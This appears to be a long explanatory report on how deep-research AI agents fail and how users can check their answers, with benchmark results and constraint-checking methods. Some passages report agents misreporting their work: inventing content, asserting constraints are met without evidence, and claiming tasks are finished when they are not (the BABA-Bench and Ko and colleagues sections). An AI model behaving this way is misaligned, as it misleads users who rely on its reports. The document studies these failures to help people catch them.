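After reading a page, the model has to decide whether to continue in the same direction. Yu and colleagues use the term *rabbit hole* for when an agent follows barely relevant links for several steps without turning back. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes agents that repeat the same ineffective action, and others that give up too soon. Agents can also rely too heavily on early findings. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested six agents for such failures and found this anchoring effect, along with errors that spread from one step to the next.

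*Premature stopping* means answering before the evidence is complete. In 2025, FutureSearch noticed that models often stopped at the first thing that looked like a solution, and thought ChatGPT with o3 might have done so well partly because it tended to double-check its findings. The user can ask for this by telling the model to test its candidate against every condition before answering, though a request for a list needs a separate rule for when to stop.

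The model can introduce errors when it writes its answer, even if the search went well. Yu and colleagues distinguish three types in long reports: overlooking contradictions between sources, inventing content to fill gaps (*synthesis hallucination*), and losing track of the user's constraints (*goal drifting*). Combining findings seems to be much riskier than copying them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined systems that divide the work among several agents. In one system, the searching agent made mistakes in 3.8 percent of sampled snippet extractions, but in 62 percent of sampled sentences that combined information. That agent ran on a weaker model than the agent in charge, so a better model would probably make mistakes in fewer than 62 percent of such sentences.

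### How often each error occurred

Yu and colleagues collected complete records, or *traces*, of two models working through 403 search questions from four test sets. They had GPT-5 read each trace and classify what went wrong. The table gives totals for all four sets combined.

| Error | Step in the loop | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective queries | Choosing a query | 79 | 67 |
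| Surface-level skimming | Reading snippets | 34 | 38 |
| Observation neglect | Using the evidence | 50 | 6 |
| Rabbit hole | Revising | 26 | 5 |
| Premature stopping | Stopping | 18 | 174 |
| No error | | 198 | 113 |

GPT-5-mini's main weakness was stopping too early, while MiroThinker kept going but wrote poor queries and overlooked evidence. Ineffective queries accounted for 47 of MiroThinker's errors and 41 of GPT-5-mini's on BrowseComp, but only three each on GAIA, which fits the finding that BrowseComp runs usually go wrong early. The published counts for MiroThinker add up to 405 instead of 403, a discrepancy too small to matter.

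Yu and colleagues had two research systems write long reports on 100 tasks each. The system built on GPT-5 drifted from the user's constraints in 51 reports, invented content in 25 and neglected contradictions in 10, while 44 reports had no errors. The system built on the open model Step-3.5-Flash drifted in 7 reports, invented content in 80 and neglected contradictions in 23, while 13 had no errors. Some reports had more than one error.

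These rates do not describe current frontier models, because the study used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and smaller open models. On the BrowseComp questions, MiroThinker got 17 percent right and GPT-5-mini 15 percent, whereas OpenAI reports 91.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra on that benchmark. The error types are still worth watching for.

A weakness in the method is that GPT-5 could see the correct answer when it judged the search traces, and it was supposed to mark a search as successful only if the agent had found matching information. Models with more error-free traces were therefore bound, to some extent, to have more correct answers too. Yu and colleagues take this pattern as support for their classification.

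For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into stretches of work with a single aim, such as finding candidates or verifying a date. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them against the record of the run. A failed search or a tentative guess counted as an error only if the agent went on to treat an unsupported claim as settled.

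By this standard, 67.7 percent of the runs contained at least one error, as did 36.9 percent of the runs that ended in a correct answer. Agents rarely made errors in retrieval, relative to how often they did it, and made them much more often when choosing between candidates or writing the final answer. They misused constraints mainly when making decisions. Missing evidence was the most frequent fault, but skipped checks and misread constraints were more closely associated with a wrong answer.

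This doesn't necessarily conflict with the many ineffective queries in the other study, because the two teams counted different things. Yu and colleagues looked for the main reason a search fell short, while Wang and colleagues looked for the moment when an agent relied on something it hadn't established. A run can fit both descriptions if poor queries find nothing useful and the agent settles for a weak candidate.

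Another model can't reliably find the mistake when given the trace. Wang and colleagues gave four models traces that each contained at least one error, and the models identified the first error only 10 to 16 percent of the time. A procedure designed for this task, which lists the agent's claims and looks for the evidence behind each one, raised the rate to between 20 and 24 percent. A user with limited time will probably learn more by checking the claims in the answer than by searching the trace for the original mistake.

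### Persistence, and the cost of a long history

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models to search for longer. The model attempts a question many times, an automatic grader rewards the runs that end in a correct answer, and training makes the choices in those runs more likely. If a question takes thirty searches, runs that stop after five will rarely earn a reward, so the model learns to keep going. But a reward based only on the final answer reinforces lucky runs as well as sound ones. It would also reinforce runs that contain errors, which made up more than a third of the successful runs studied by Wang and colleagues.

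More time also helps, up to a point. Java and colleagues compared deep research products with reasoning models limited to about 30 seconds of thinking. One task was to find papers that used a given set of datasets. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 0.72 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, while the company's o4-mini scored 0.11. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves. Reading more pages was not enough by itself. On questions about datasets, Perplexity's product consulted about twice as many sources as OpenAI's but scored lower. OpenAI's product explored more separate directions and backtracked more often.

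A long search eventually reaches the limit of the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. Many systems then use *compaction*, which replaces most of the history with a summary. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the model writes a summary when the remaining space falls below a set threshold, then continues with that summary and the most recent steps. *RECAP* (2026) explains that if the space runs out again, the next summary covers the previous one and everything since. By then, any detail the first summary omitted is lost unless the system has stored it elsewhere.

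According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a summary can lose constraints, instructions and the reasons for earlier decisions. In the vaccination search, the note "Cyprus: 86 percent, passes" would be enough to cause an error because it omits the year, 2021. Training doesn't easily prevent such omissions. *RECAP* points out that the final reward also depends on many later actions, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular summary was good.

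There is no proven remedy yet. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* compared five compaction methods on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None consistently did better than letting the model write its own summary, not even a method that saved the full history to a file. The tests involved long programming and machine-learning tasks, so results for web research may differ. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, now has an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of the history.

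OpenAI also says that its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. Someone who corrects a model partway through a long search should repeat the conditions that still apply. For example, they could write "Use the 2023 figures, and keep the population, life expectancy and measles limits as before" instead of just "Use the 2023 figures". This puts the constraints back among the most recent steps, which compaction normally leaves intact.

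## Checking a single answer against every constraint

When a search ends in one name, date or place, the user has only one answer to check against each constraint. Models have become very good at finding such answers. Most of the evidence comes from BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts.

### Questions written backwards

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 with 1,266 questions, each with a short answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) calls BrowseComp's construction inverted because the question writers started from the answer. A writer might pick a school, collect some true but unremarkable details about it, and then ask which school they describe. One question's clues include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Many schools fit each clue, so a searcher has little to start from, but someone with the school's name only needs to look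 up a few dates.

Fan and colleagues had people attempt BrowseComp questions using only web search, and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The participants solved 30 percent of the questions.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI's 2025 deep research product got about half of the questions right. The table shows the scores since then. The scores for 2025 products come from Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, those for December 2025 to July 2026 from Steel.dev, those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, and the last two from LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*.

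| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% |
| 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | 68.9% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents in parallel | 92.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% |
| November 2026 | LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% |

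Steel.dev's notes also list a score of 93.3 percent for a team of agents running Claude Mythos 5. Models with downloadable weights have scored almost as high. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reports 91.2 percent for the Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

The leading scores have barely moved since April, and gaps of a point or two mean little, because chance alone could shift a score of 91.5 percent by about 1.5 points either way on a fresh set of 1,266 similar questions. Scores also depend on the setup. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, got 89.0 percent from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and a limit of 25 turns, while OpenAI's table lists 90.8 percent for the same model. Steel.dev lists two scores for one Qwen3.5 model, 78.6 percent when it discards its old history and 69.0 percent with a simpler way of shortening it.

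### How far the scores carry over to users' questions

The scores are good evidence that a current model, given enough searches, can usually find an obscure fact that most people would give up looking for. But users' questions often differ from BrowseComp's, which each have exactly one short, unchanging answer that the person asking knows exists. When someone is choosing a city or a supplier, several options may meet the constraints, or none may, and the answer may change over time.

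Answers to a public test can also leak onto the web. If somebody posts a question with its answer, an agent that finds the post earns a point without doing the research. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a set of search tests that all use one fixed collection of 553 million documents, excludes any question for which a single document revealed both the question and the answer.

A subtler problem is that models can answer many of the questions without searching. When Fan and colleagues took away all tools, MiniMax M2.5 still got 44.5 percent of the BrowseComp questions right in at least one of four attempts. When they gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer, MiniMax's score fell to 8.0 percent. The drop would be less worrying if the model had declined to answer for lack of evidence, but the score doesn't distinguish refusals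 from wrong answers.

The search records suggest that the models tend to guess first. More than half of their queries started from an idea the model produced itself, not from something it had read. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the four models examined used it less than a third of the time.

Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions to reduce the role of memory, each depending on at least one little-reported fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. With search, 11 models scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, with GPT-5.4 falling from 72.1 to 43.2 percent. People did about equally well on both sets (30 and 31 percent), so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. All 11 models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Users asking about last month's events are still likely to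 see more errors than a BrowseComp score suggests.

### Why a right-looking answer can fail a constraint

A model can reach the correct answer to a test question without checking every constraint. *FORT-Searcher*, a study of how to write search questions that resist shortcuts, shows why. Let Ans(*P*) be the set of candidates that satisfy all the constraints in *P*. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) calls a subset *P* of the question's constraints *identifying* if

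Ans(*P*) = {*y*\*},

where *y*\* is the correct answer. Once a solver has evidence for an identifying subset, it can stop, because the question's writer has guaranteed that *y*\* meets the other constraints as well.

Unlike a benchmark question, a user's question isn't guaranteed to have an answer that meets every condition. Suppose a user sets three conditions for a film, and only one film meets the first two. On a benchmark, that film has to be the answer. For a user's question, it may fail the third condition, in which case the right reply is that no film qualifies. A model that has learned to stop checking once some of the conditions leave only one candidate will name the film anyway.

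Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, measured how often agents leave constraints unchecked. They took 215 questions, each with at least three independent constraints, from five existing tests, including BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, went through each search step by step and kept a ledger with two entries for each pairing of a candidate answer and a constraint. The first entry recorded whether the search results showed that the candidate met the constraint, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown. The second recorded whether the agent believed that the candidate met the constraint.

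An answer *a* is *underverified* if, for at least one constraint *C*ᵢ,

*E*(*a*, *C*ᵢ) ≠ satisfied,

where *E* is the state of the evidence when the agent stops. Ko and colleagues call the underlying error *illusory completion*: the agent treats the task as finished although a constraint is still open or has already failed. People who reviewed the ledger's verdicts on underverified answers found them accurate 93 percent of the time.

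The table shows a selection of the agents. ReAct is a simple method in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching.

| Agent | Correct | Underverified |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% |
| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |

More accurate agents tended to underverify fewer answers, but even the best underverified their answers to about half the questions. Tongyi DeepResearch gave correct but underverified answers 19.1 percent of the time, so a score based on correct answers alone would not reveal the skipped checks.

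Ko and colleagues found four ways this happened. The film task from COCOONBENCH, in which two films match until someone checks the studio, can illustrate all four.

| Pattern | What the agent would do in the film task |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | State that the studio matches, without having found a page about it |
| Overlooked refutation | Find a page that names a different studio, and keep the film |
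| Stagnation | Repeat much the same search for the studio, learn nothing, and answer |
| Premature exit | Never look up the studio |

Several patterns can occur in one search. Of the three with published rates, Tongyi DeepResearch showed stagnation most often (40 percent), then premature exit (33 percent) and bare assertion (20 percent). Its training in long searches seems to have made it less likely than a ReAct agent with a 20-billion-parameter model to quit early (33 percent against 55) but more likely to claim something it hadn't found (20 percent against 7).

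### How far these agents are from the frontier

Ko and colleagues tested only agents built on open models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. Wizwand lists Tongyi DeepResearch at 43.4 percent on BrowseComp, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score. The rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model leaves a constraint unresolved.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 questions adapted from BrowseComp. They had broken each question into reasoning steps and had a list of documents supporting each step. The model answered 85.0 percent of the questions correctly, but on average its searches returned a supporting document for only 75.5 percent of the steps. Without search it answered 52.5 percent correctly, so it could probably fill some of the gaps from memory. The 75.5 percent figure may be too low, because the list is incomplete, or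 too high, because a document counted even if the model never opened it.

GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered all 12 questions it had missed once the team gave it the supporting documents. It had mostly failed to find the evidence or overlooked it in the search results. A user who spots an unconfirmed constraint can therefore often get the right answer by pasting in the missing page.

Newer models also report that they have finished when they haven't. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents handle cases for patients, 233 of 717 clear claims of completion (32 percent) came from runs that had not achieved everything required. The models tested included Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. The error is the same in research, but the percentage doesn't carry over because handling a patient's case is a different task.

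### Telling right answers from wrong ones by the search

If skipped constraints lead to wrong answers, search records should show some warning signs. Sang and colleagues looked for them in 1,350 search records from five agents that each attempted 270 questions. Three of the agents used open models of 30 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained to search. The other two ran GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B inside the Tongyi agent. GPT-5 was the strongest of these models, and Wizwand lists its score on BrowseComp as 54.9 percent, so the models in this study are also some way behind the best current ones.

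A program and a language model turned each record into a graph. Its arrows run from each search to whatever its results contributed to, which may be a later query or the final answer. The automatic graphs agreed well with 100 that people had drawn by hand (an F1 of 0.86). Sang and colleagues then computed three measures:

- *Shape* is whether the evidence is arranged as the question requires. Sequential constraints call for one focused chain, whereas the evidence for parallel constraints should lead directly to the answer.
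- *Constraint grounding* is the share of the question's constraints that take part in supporting the answer. A parallel constraint counts if it appears in a query whose results feed directly into the answer, and a sequential one if it lies on the longest chain leading there.
- *Prior-knowledge reliance* is the use of facts that the agent never found in its searches. For sequential questions, the measure is simply whether the answer contains such a fact. For parallel ones, it is how many of the queries behind the answer rest on unsupported information.

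The next table shows how well the measures separated right answers from wrong ones, given as AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct search gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one by the same agent, so 0.5 is no better than chance. WebWalker is a test of finding information by moving through websites.

| Questions | Shape | With grounding | With prior knowledge as well |
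|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, sequential | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| WebWalker, parallel | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| DeepSearchQA, sequential | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| DeepSearchQA, parallel | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 |

With a cut-off on the combined score, the method classified 77.6 percent of the searches correctly. GPT-5.2 classified 73.8 percent correctly when it judged from the full record.

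Sang and colleagues also tried a variation on the grounding measure that gave credit for a constraint if it appeared in any query. The AUC for grounding on BrowseComp dropped from 0.764 to 0.459, no better than chance. An agent may search for a constraint while considering a different candidate, or ignore what it finds. Users who look through a model's searches can therefore spot constraints it never looked into, but they can't confirm that its answer meets the others.

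An orderly search can also start from a wrong assumption. Sang and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the score didn't match the outcome, and in 68 of them the search scored well but the answer was wrong. In one of these, the agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It kept collecting facts about them and never reconsidered, even though some of those facts contradicted the question.

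### How small error rates add up

Even a reliable model will slip now and then if it has enough constraints to handle. Suppose a question has six, and the model handles each one correctly 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all six right is

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83.

The model would then mishandle at least one constraint in about one answer in six. To get all six constraints right 97 percent of the time, it would need to get each one right 99.5 percent of the time. The share of correct answers could be higher than 83 percent, because an answer can be correct even if the model skipped a check.

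The errors may well not be independent. If the model confuses two people with the same name, it will look up every later fact about the wrong person. If it stops early, it may leave three constraints unchecked. Errors that cluster like this affect fewer answers. If all six constraints always succeeded or failed together, 97 percent of answers would be clean. If no two errors ever fell in the same answer, each constraint would spoil a different 3 percent of answers, leaving 82 percent clean. The true figure therefore lies between 82 and 97 percent, and assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

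The 97 percent may also be an average over easy and hard constraints. A model that always gets five constraints right and gets the sixth right 82 percent of the time also averages 97 percent, and 82 percent of its answers get all six right. In that case, the user would do best to spend the time checking the hard constraint.

The risk of accepting a wrong answer also grows with the number of near misses a model examines. It may examine ten, each of which fails a single constraint, before it reaches the right answer. If it has a 3 percent chance of overlooking each failure, the chance that it accepts one of the ten is about 26 percent. The wrong answers it accepts are thus likely to meet almost every constraint.

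### The constraint table

The most dependable check is a table with one row per constraint and columns for the evidence, the page and a verdict. It takes five steps:

1. Copy the constraints from the original request, not from the model's summary of it, which may have dropped one. Give each its own row. "A Canadian company founded before 1990" needs two.
2. For each row, open the page that the model cites and copy the passage that settles the matter, including any date, unit or definition.
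3. Make sure that every passage is about the same person, place or thing. A matching name is not enough.
4. Enter one of three verdicts: met, failed or not shown. If the page says nothing about the constraint, the verdict is "not shown", however confident the model sounds.
5. If every row says "met", search for a rival candidate.

A candidate that fails one constraint can be rejected, so it saves time to start with the constraint the model gives the least detail about. If each step of the question depends on the one before, it is better to start with the first step, because if that is wrong, the rest doesn't matter.

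Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues made a table of this kind for every question they considered. One BrowseComp question requires following two magazine articles to a letter and identifying who wrote it. The answer is Edward Winslow, a passenger on the *Mayflower*. The table below is a condensed version of theirs.

| Constraint | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A magazine ran an article about a certain person in the twentieth century | Hannah Breece fits the clues, but the pages found concern a book | Not shown |
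| The person served in an area bounded by the Bering Strait | Breece taught in Alaska from 1904 to 1918 | Met |
| The person was the editor's great-aunt | Breece was the great-aunt of Jane Jacobs, but no page makes Jacobs the magazine's editor | Not shown |
| The magazine ran another article 24 to 25 years later | No page names the magazine or dates the article | Not shown |
| The later article was about native inhabitants of the same country | An article on the Wampanoag at Plymouth, Massachusetts | Met |
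| It drew on a passenger's letter about them | Winslow's letter about the celebration of 1621 | Met |
| The letter writer's full name | Edward Winslow | Met |

The original labels the three doubtful rows "partial", but they count as "not shown" here because no page fully establishes them. All three concern the magazine, which nobody had identified. The answer is right, but a user who didn't know that would have good reason to look for the magazine before relying on the answer.

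Sometimes the constraint is wrong. Another BrowseComp question describes a former "head of state" who shares a first name with a Disney character. The description refers to Moana Carcasses of Vanuatu, who was prime minister and so head of government, not head of state. A strict checker would have rejected the right country. When a candidate meets every constraint but one, and the user wrote that one from memory, the constraint is worth checking too.

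A model can fill in the table if asked, preferably while it searches. Ko and colleagues tried something similar with a helper program that updated a list of constraints after each search and showed the agent which ones had evidence. With gpt-oss-120b, correct answers rose from 39.1 to 50.7 percent and underverified answers fell from 76.3 to 49.8 percent. Forcing the same agent to search for about 27 more turns raised accuracy to only 41.3 percent. The strongest agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, improved much less with the helper, from 56.7 to 58.9 percent. The helper also recorded only what the search results showed, whereas a model that fills in its own table may enter "met" without having found evidence, so the user still has to open the pages.

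### Looking for a rival

A candidate can meet every constraint and still not be the only answer. One question in HotpotQA, an older test of combining facts from several documents, asks which award went to the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle. The expected answer is the Nobel Prize, but Isidor Rabi won several awards, and each fits the question. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues made the answer unique by asking for an award he won after 1942 but before 1948.

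A question written backwards from its answer may also have other correct answers, because the writer knows only that the chosen one fits the clues. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore had one AI agent look for alternatives to each answer and a second agent check what it found. The agents looked for pages that list items of the right type, checked likely alternatives by name, and searched for the description without the candidate's name. Users can do the same on a small scale. They can also ask a second model the question without showing it the first answer, much as Fan and colleagues had several models propose alternatives for people to check.

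A search that turns up no rival is only weak evidence that none exists. To rule out a possible rival, the user needs to find a constraint it fails, and a lack of information about the rival isn't enough. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did not accept a question until they had resolved every plausible alternative.

This is why confirming a named candidate is cheap and proving that it is the only one is expensive. With *n* constraints, a named candidate takes *n* checks. If there are *N* possible candidates, proof of uniqueness takes at least

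*n* + (*N* − 1)

checks, because each of the others has to fail at least one constraint. For six constraints and 200 countries, that makes 6 checks for the named country and at least 205 for the proof. At a minute each, the first takes six minutes and the second almost three and a half hours. A table that covers every country can shorten the work greatly, since one glance down a column may eliminate most of them.

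There is usually no full list of people, companies or articles to work from, so *N* is unknown. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that to be certain, they would have had to check all 553 million documents in their collection, which was not feasible, and the web is far larger. The same problem arises whenever a user needs to know that a list is complete.

How much of this work is worthwhile depends on the question. Someone who needs any hotel that meets four conditions can stop at the first one that passes. Someone trying to identify who wrote a letter should search reasonably well for other candidates and describe the result as the only match found. A question that asks for the cheapest, largest or earliest option always requires comparing it with the others, and models may cut that comparison short. In the hardest version of a simulated shop in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed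 50 times to buy the best product for the request. Each time, it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something that met the requirements.

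## Checking a list for missing and wrong items

Testing each item on a list against every constraint finds the wrong items but not the missing ones. The answer doesn't show which items the model never came across, and there is rarely a web page that gives the correct total.

### Why "find all" is harder than "find one"

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, compare exhaustive search to looking through a shuffled pack of cards. If *k* target cards lie at random among *N*, someone who turns the cards over one by one will, on average, reach the last target at card number

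(*N* + 1) × *k* / (*k* + 1).

Finding all four aces in a shuffled pack of 52 means turning over about 42 cards on average, whereas finding the first takes about 11. A player who didn't know that a pack has four aces would have to turn over all 52 cards to be sure of having found every one.

Searching the web is usually easier than this, because a search engine puts the likeliest pages at the top, and one of them may already have the whole list. It gets harder when each item is on a different site. In a trial by Wu and colleagues, the question was whether KAF, a virtual singer, had ever hosted a radio show, and if so, which show had the most episodes. One person concluded that KAF had never hosted one, and another found a short series. A more systematic search later found several series with far more episodes. The first person had assumed that no show existed because they hadn't found one,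 and nothing in the search results would have corrected the mistake.

Small gaps in a search compound over the items on a list, much as small error rates compound over constraints. A search that covers 90 percent of the places where items could be has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding all of a list's ten items.

Wu and colleagues measured exhaustive search directly, using tasks that a search engine can't shorten. A typical task gives the agent seven collections, such as the songs of seven artists, and asks which item produces a certain *hash*. A hash is a string of characters that a computer can easily calculate from a name, but nobody can work out the name from the hash. So the agent has to list every item and test each one. GPT-5, the strongest of nine models overall, solved 47.5 percent of the medium tasks in at least one of four attempts, but only 20 percent of the hardest.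 Newer models would presumably do better, and real questions offer more clues than a hash does.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let *S* be the set of items the model returns and *G* the set of correct items. With bars standing for the number of items in a set, precision and recall are

*P* = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*| and *R* = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|.

*F1* combines them into a single score, their harmonic mean:

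*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose ten correct items exist and the model returns nine, of which seven are right. Precision is 7/9 (0.78), recall is 7/10 (0.70), and F1 is 0.74. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two, so a list needs to do well on both to get a high F1. The table compares this answer with a very cautious list and a heavily padded one.

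| List | Returned | Right | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Padded | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The cautious and padded lists have the same F1, but they suit different users. Someone who plans to check every item is better off with the padded list, because finding its ten wrong items takes 20 short checks, while finding the five items missing from the cautious list takes a new search. Someone who will use the answer without checking it may prefer the cautious list.

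Outside a test, a user can work out the precision of a list by checking its items, but can't calculate its recall, because that requires the total number of correct items, which the user doesn't know.

### How DeepSearchQA scores a list

DeepSearchQA's 900 questions cover 17 fields. A language model compares each returned item with the reference list, allowing for differences in wording and ignoring the order. Gupta and colleagues report the average F1 and also sort the answers into four classes. The examples in the table use the question about EU republics, whose correct answer is France, Italy, Romania and Portugal.

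| Class | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Every correct item and nothing else | The four countries |
| Partially correct | Some of the correct items, with or without wrong ones | France and Italy |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Every correct item and at least one wrong one | The four countries and Austria |
| Fully incorrect | No correct items | Austria |

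If a question has only one answer, a response that adds a second guess is wrong. For example, if the question is who won the 1994 World Cup, "Brazil and Italy" is wrong even though Brazil won.

In an otherwise good answer, a model may stop early and miss the obscure items, or it may find every item but add uncertain ones or some from a neighbouring category, such as Pluto in a list of planets. GPT-5 Pro stopped early on a question about the punctuality of US airports. It found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, but stopped after reporting that it couldn't open the file. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent found the same data, kept searching and got part of the answer. On another question, GPT-5 Pro listed the botanists whose papers are in a library but failed to remove those who had held a certain professorship.

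The next table shows some of the first scores, from December 2025, in percent. The partially correct column is 100 minus the sum of the other three classes.

| System | Fully correct | Partially correct | Extraneous answers | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 12.6 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 20.1 | 66.5 |
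| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0 | 21.2 | 4.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 |

Scores have risen considerably since then. In July 2026, LLM Reference listed Kimi K3 with an F1 of 95.0. The comparable score for the Gemini agent is its F1 of 81.9, not the 66.1 percent of its answers that were fully correct. An average F1 doesn't show how many lists were perfect, but the older scores allow a rough estimate. The Gemini agent's imperfect answers had an average F1 of about 47. If Kimi K3's imperfect answers were equally poor, they made up about 9 percent of its answers. If they were only slightly wrong, with an average F1 of 75, they made up 20 percent.

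OpenRouter scores the same questions all or nothing. Its best result, from August 2026, is 77.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 745 of the 900 questions. The model could read only excerpts from the search results, not whole pages, so it would probably have done better in a full research product. With the same search provider, Opus 5's score rose from 34.8 percent with one search turn to 58.0 percent with up to five and 77.0 percent with up to 25.

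One failed run in OpenRouter's tests shows how a list can be incomplete even when every item on it is correct. The question asked which universities in the world's top 20 for 2021 were also in the American top 10 and in the world's top 10 for arts and humanities, according to the QS rankings. The model answered Harvard and Yale. Columbia, Princeton and Stanford also qualified, but the model had never searched separately for the American ranking. Precision was 1.00 and recall 0.40, so a user who checked both universities would have found nothing wrong. Looking through the model's searches for each of the three rankings would have shown that one was missing.

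The reference lists can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues point out that if the people compiling a list miss some items, a model that finds them will lose marks for correct answers. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions about fixed dates or static sources. They also had reviewers research each question without seeing the expected answer, and dropped questions that turned out to be ambiguous.

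### Longer lists and scattered facts

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find every computer science paper that fits a description, using 1,111 queries with 5 to 200 correct papers each. The table gives the recall of PaperScout, the best of the specialised search systems tested.

| Correct papers | Queries | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5–25 | 457 | 0.405 |
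| 26–50 | 218 | 0.371 |
| 51–100 | 225 | 0.304 |
| 101–150 | 130 | 0.281 |
| 151–200 | 81 | 0.278 |

At these rates, PaperScout would miss about 9 papers out of 15, but about 126 out of 175.

Frontier models do much better. On a separate set of 100 queries, GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 0.648 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.415, compared with 0.291 for PaperScout's small model. The GPT-5.6 Sol average leaves out six runs that failed. GPT-5.6 Sol also made twice as many tool calls as Gemini and looked at about 1,100 candidate papers per query, compared with Gemini's 420.

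Even GPT-5.6 Sol found only 40.5 percent of the papers for queries that excluded something, compared with 81.7 percent for queries that named a setting such as a particular dataset. Pan and colleagues think that models may treat the excluded topic as something to search for. One query was for papers on remote but not local data replication, and all three specialised agents missed all eight correct papers. A user could try asking for the broader set first and then removing the papers that don't fit.

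The recall figures are approximate because language models compiled the reference lists from titles and abstracts. When experts rechecked 150 papers that the models had scored as full matches, they agreed with the models on 129. So some of the papers the agents "missed" didn't belong on the lists.

A long list is not always harder, however. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested 20 models on filling in 228 tables from Korean web sources. One task asks for every low-cost airline flying in Korea, with its parent company, launch year, main hub and number of aircraft. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 92.8 percent for the items in the first column. Across all the models, scores for complete rows were about as good in tables of more than 30 rows as in tables of 8 to 15. The results probably differ from ScholarQuest's because a league season has a fixed number of teams and usually a page that names them all,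 while nobody keeps a list of every paper on remote data replication.

The models had more trouble with the other columns. GPT-5.5's F1 fell from 92.8 to 53.7 percent when a row counted only if every cell was right, and the model got 19.3 percent of the tables entirely correct. Its row score was 75.1 percent when one page held all the facts and 50.8 percent when they came from several sources. Part of this gap is due to difficulty, because all 27 single-page tables were in the easiest of the three levels.

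These errors matter for questions with several constraints because the facts in the cells determine which items belong on the list. In the vaccination question, for example, whether Cyprus belongs depends on its immunisation figure.

Jeong also found that the models that searched most were not the most accurate. Qwen3.6 made 66 tool calls per table and came near the bottom, while GPT-5.5 made 33 and had the best score for complete rows. OpenRouter's results show that a given model does better with a larger search allowance, which is compatible with Jeong's comparison of different models.

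### What repeated runs show

A user who sends the same request twice may get two different lists. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research system the same cybersecurity prompt ten times in April 2026. They extracted the named entities from each report, such as companies, products and hacker groups, along with the web addresses it cited. For every pair of reports, they calculated the overlap

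*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations.

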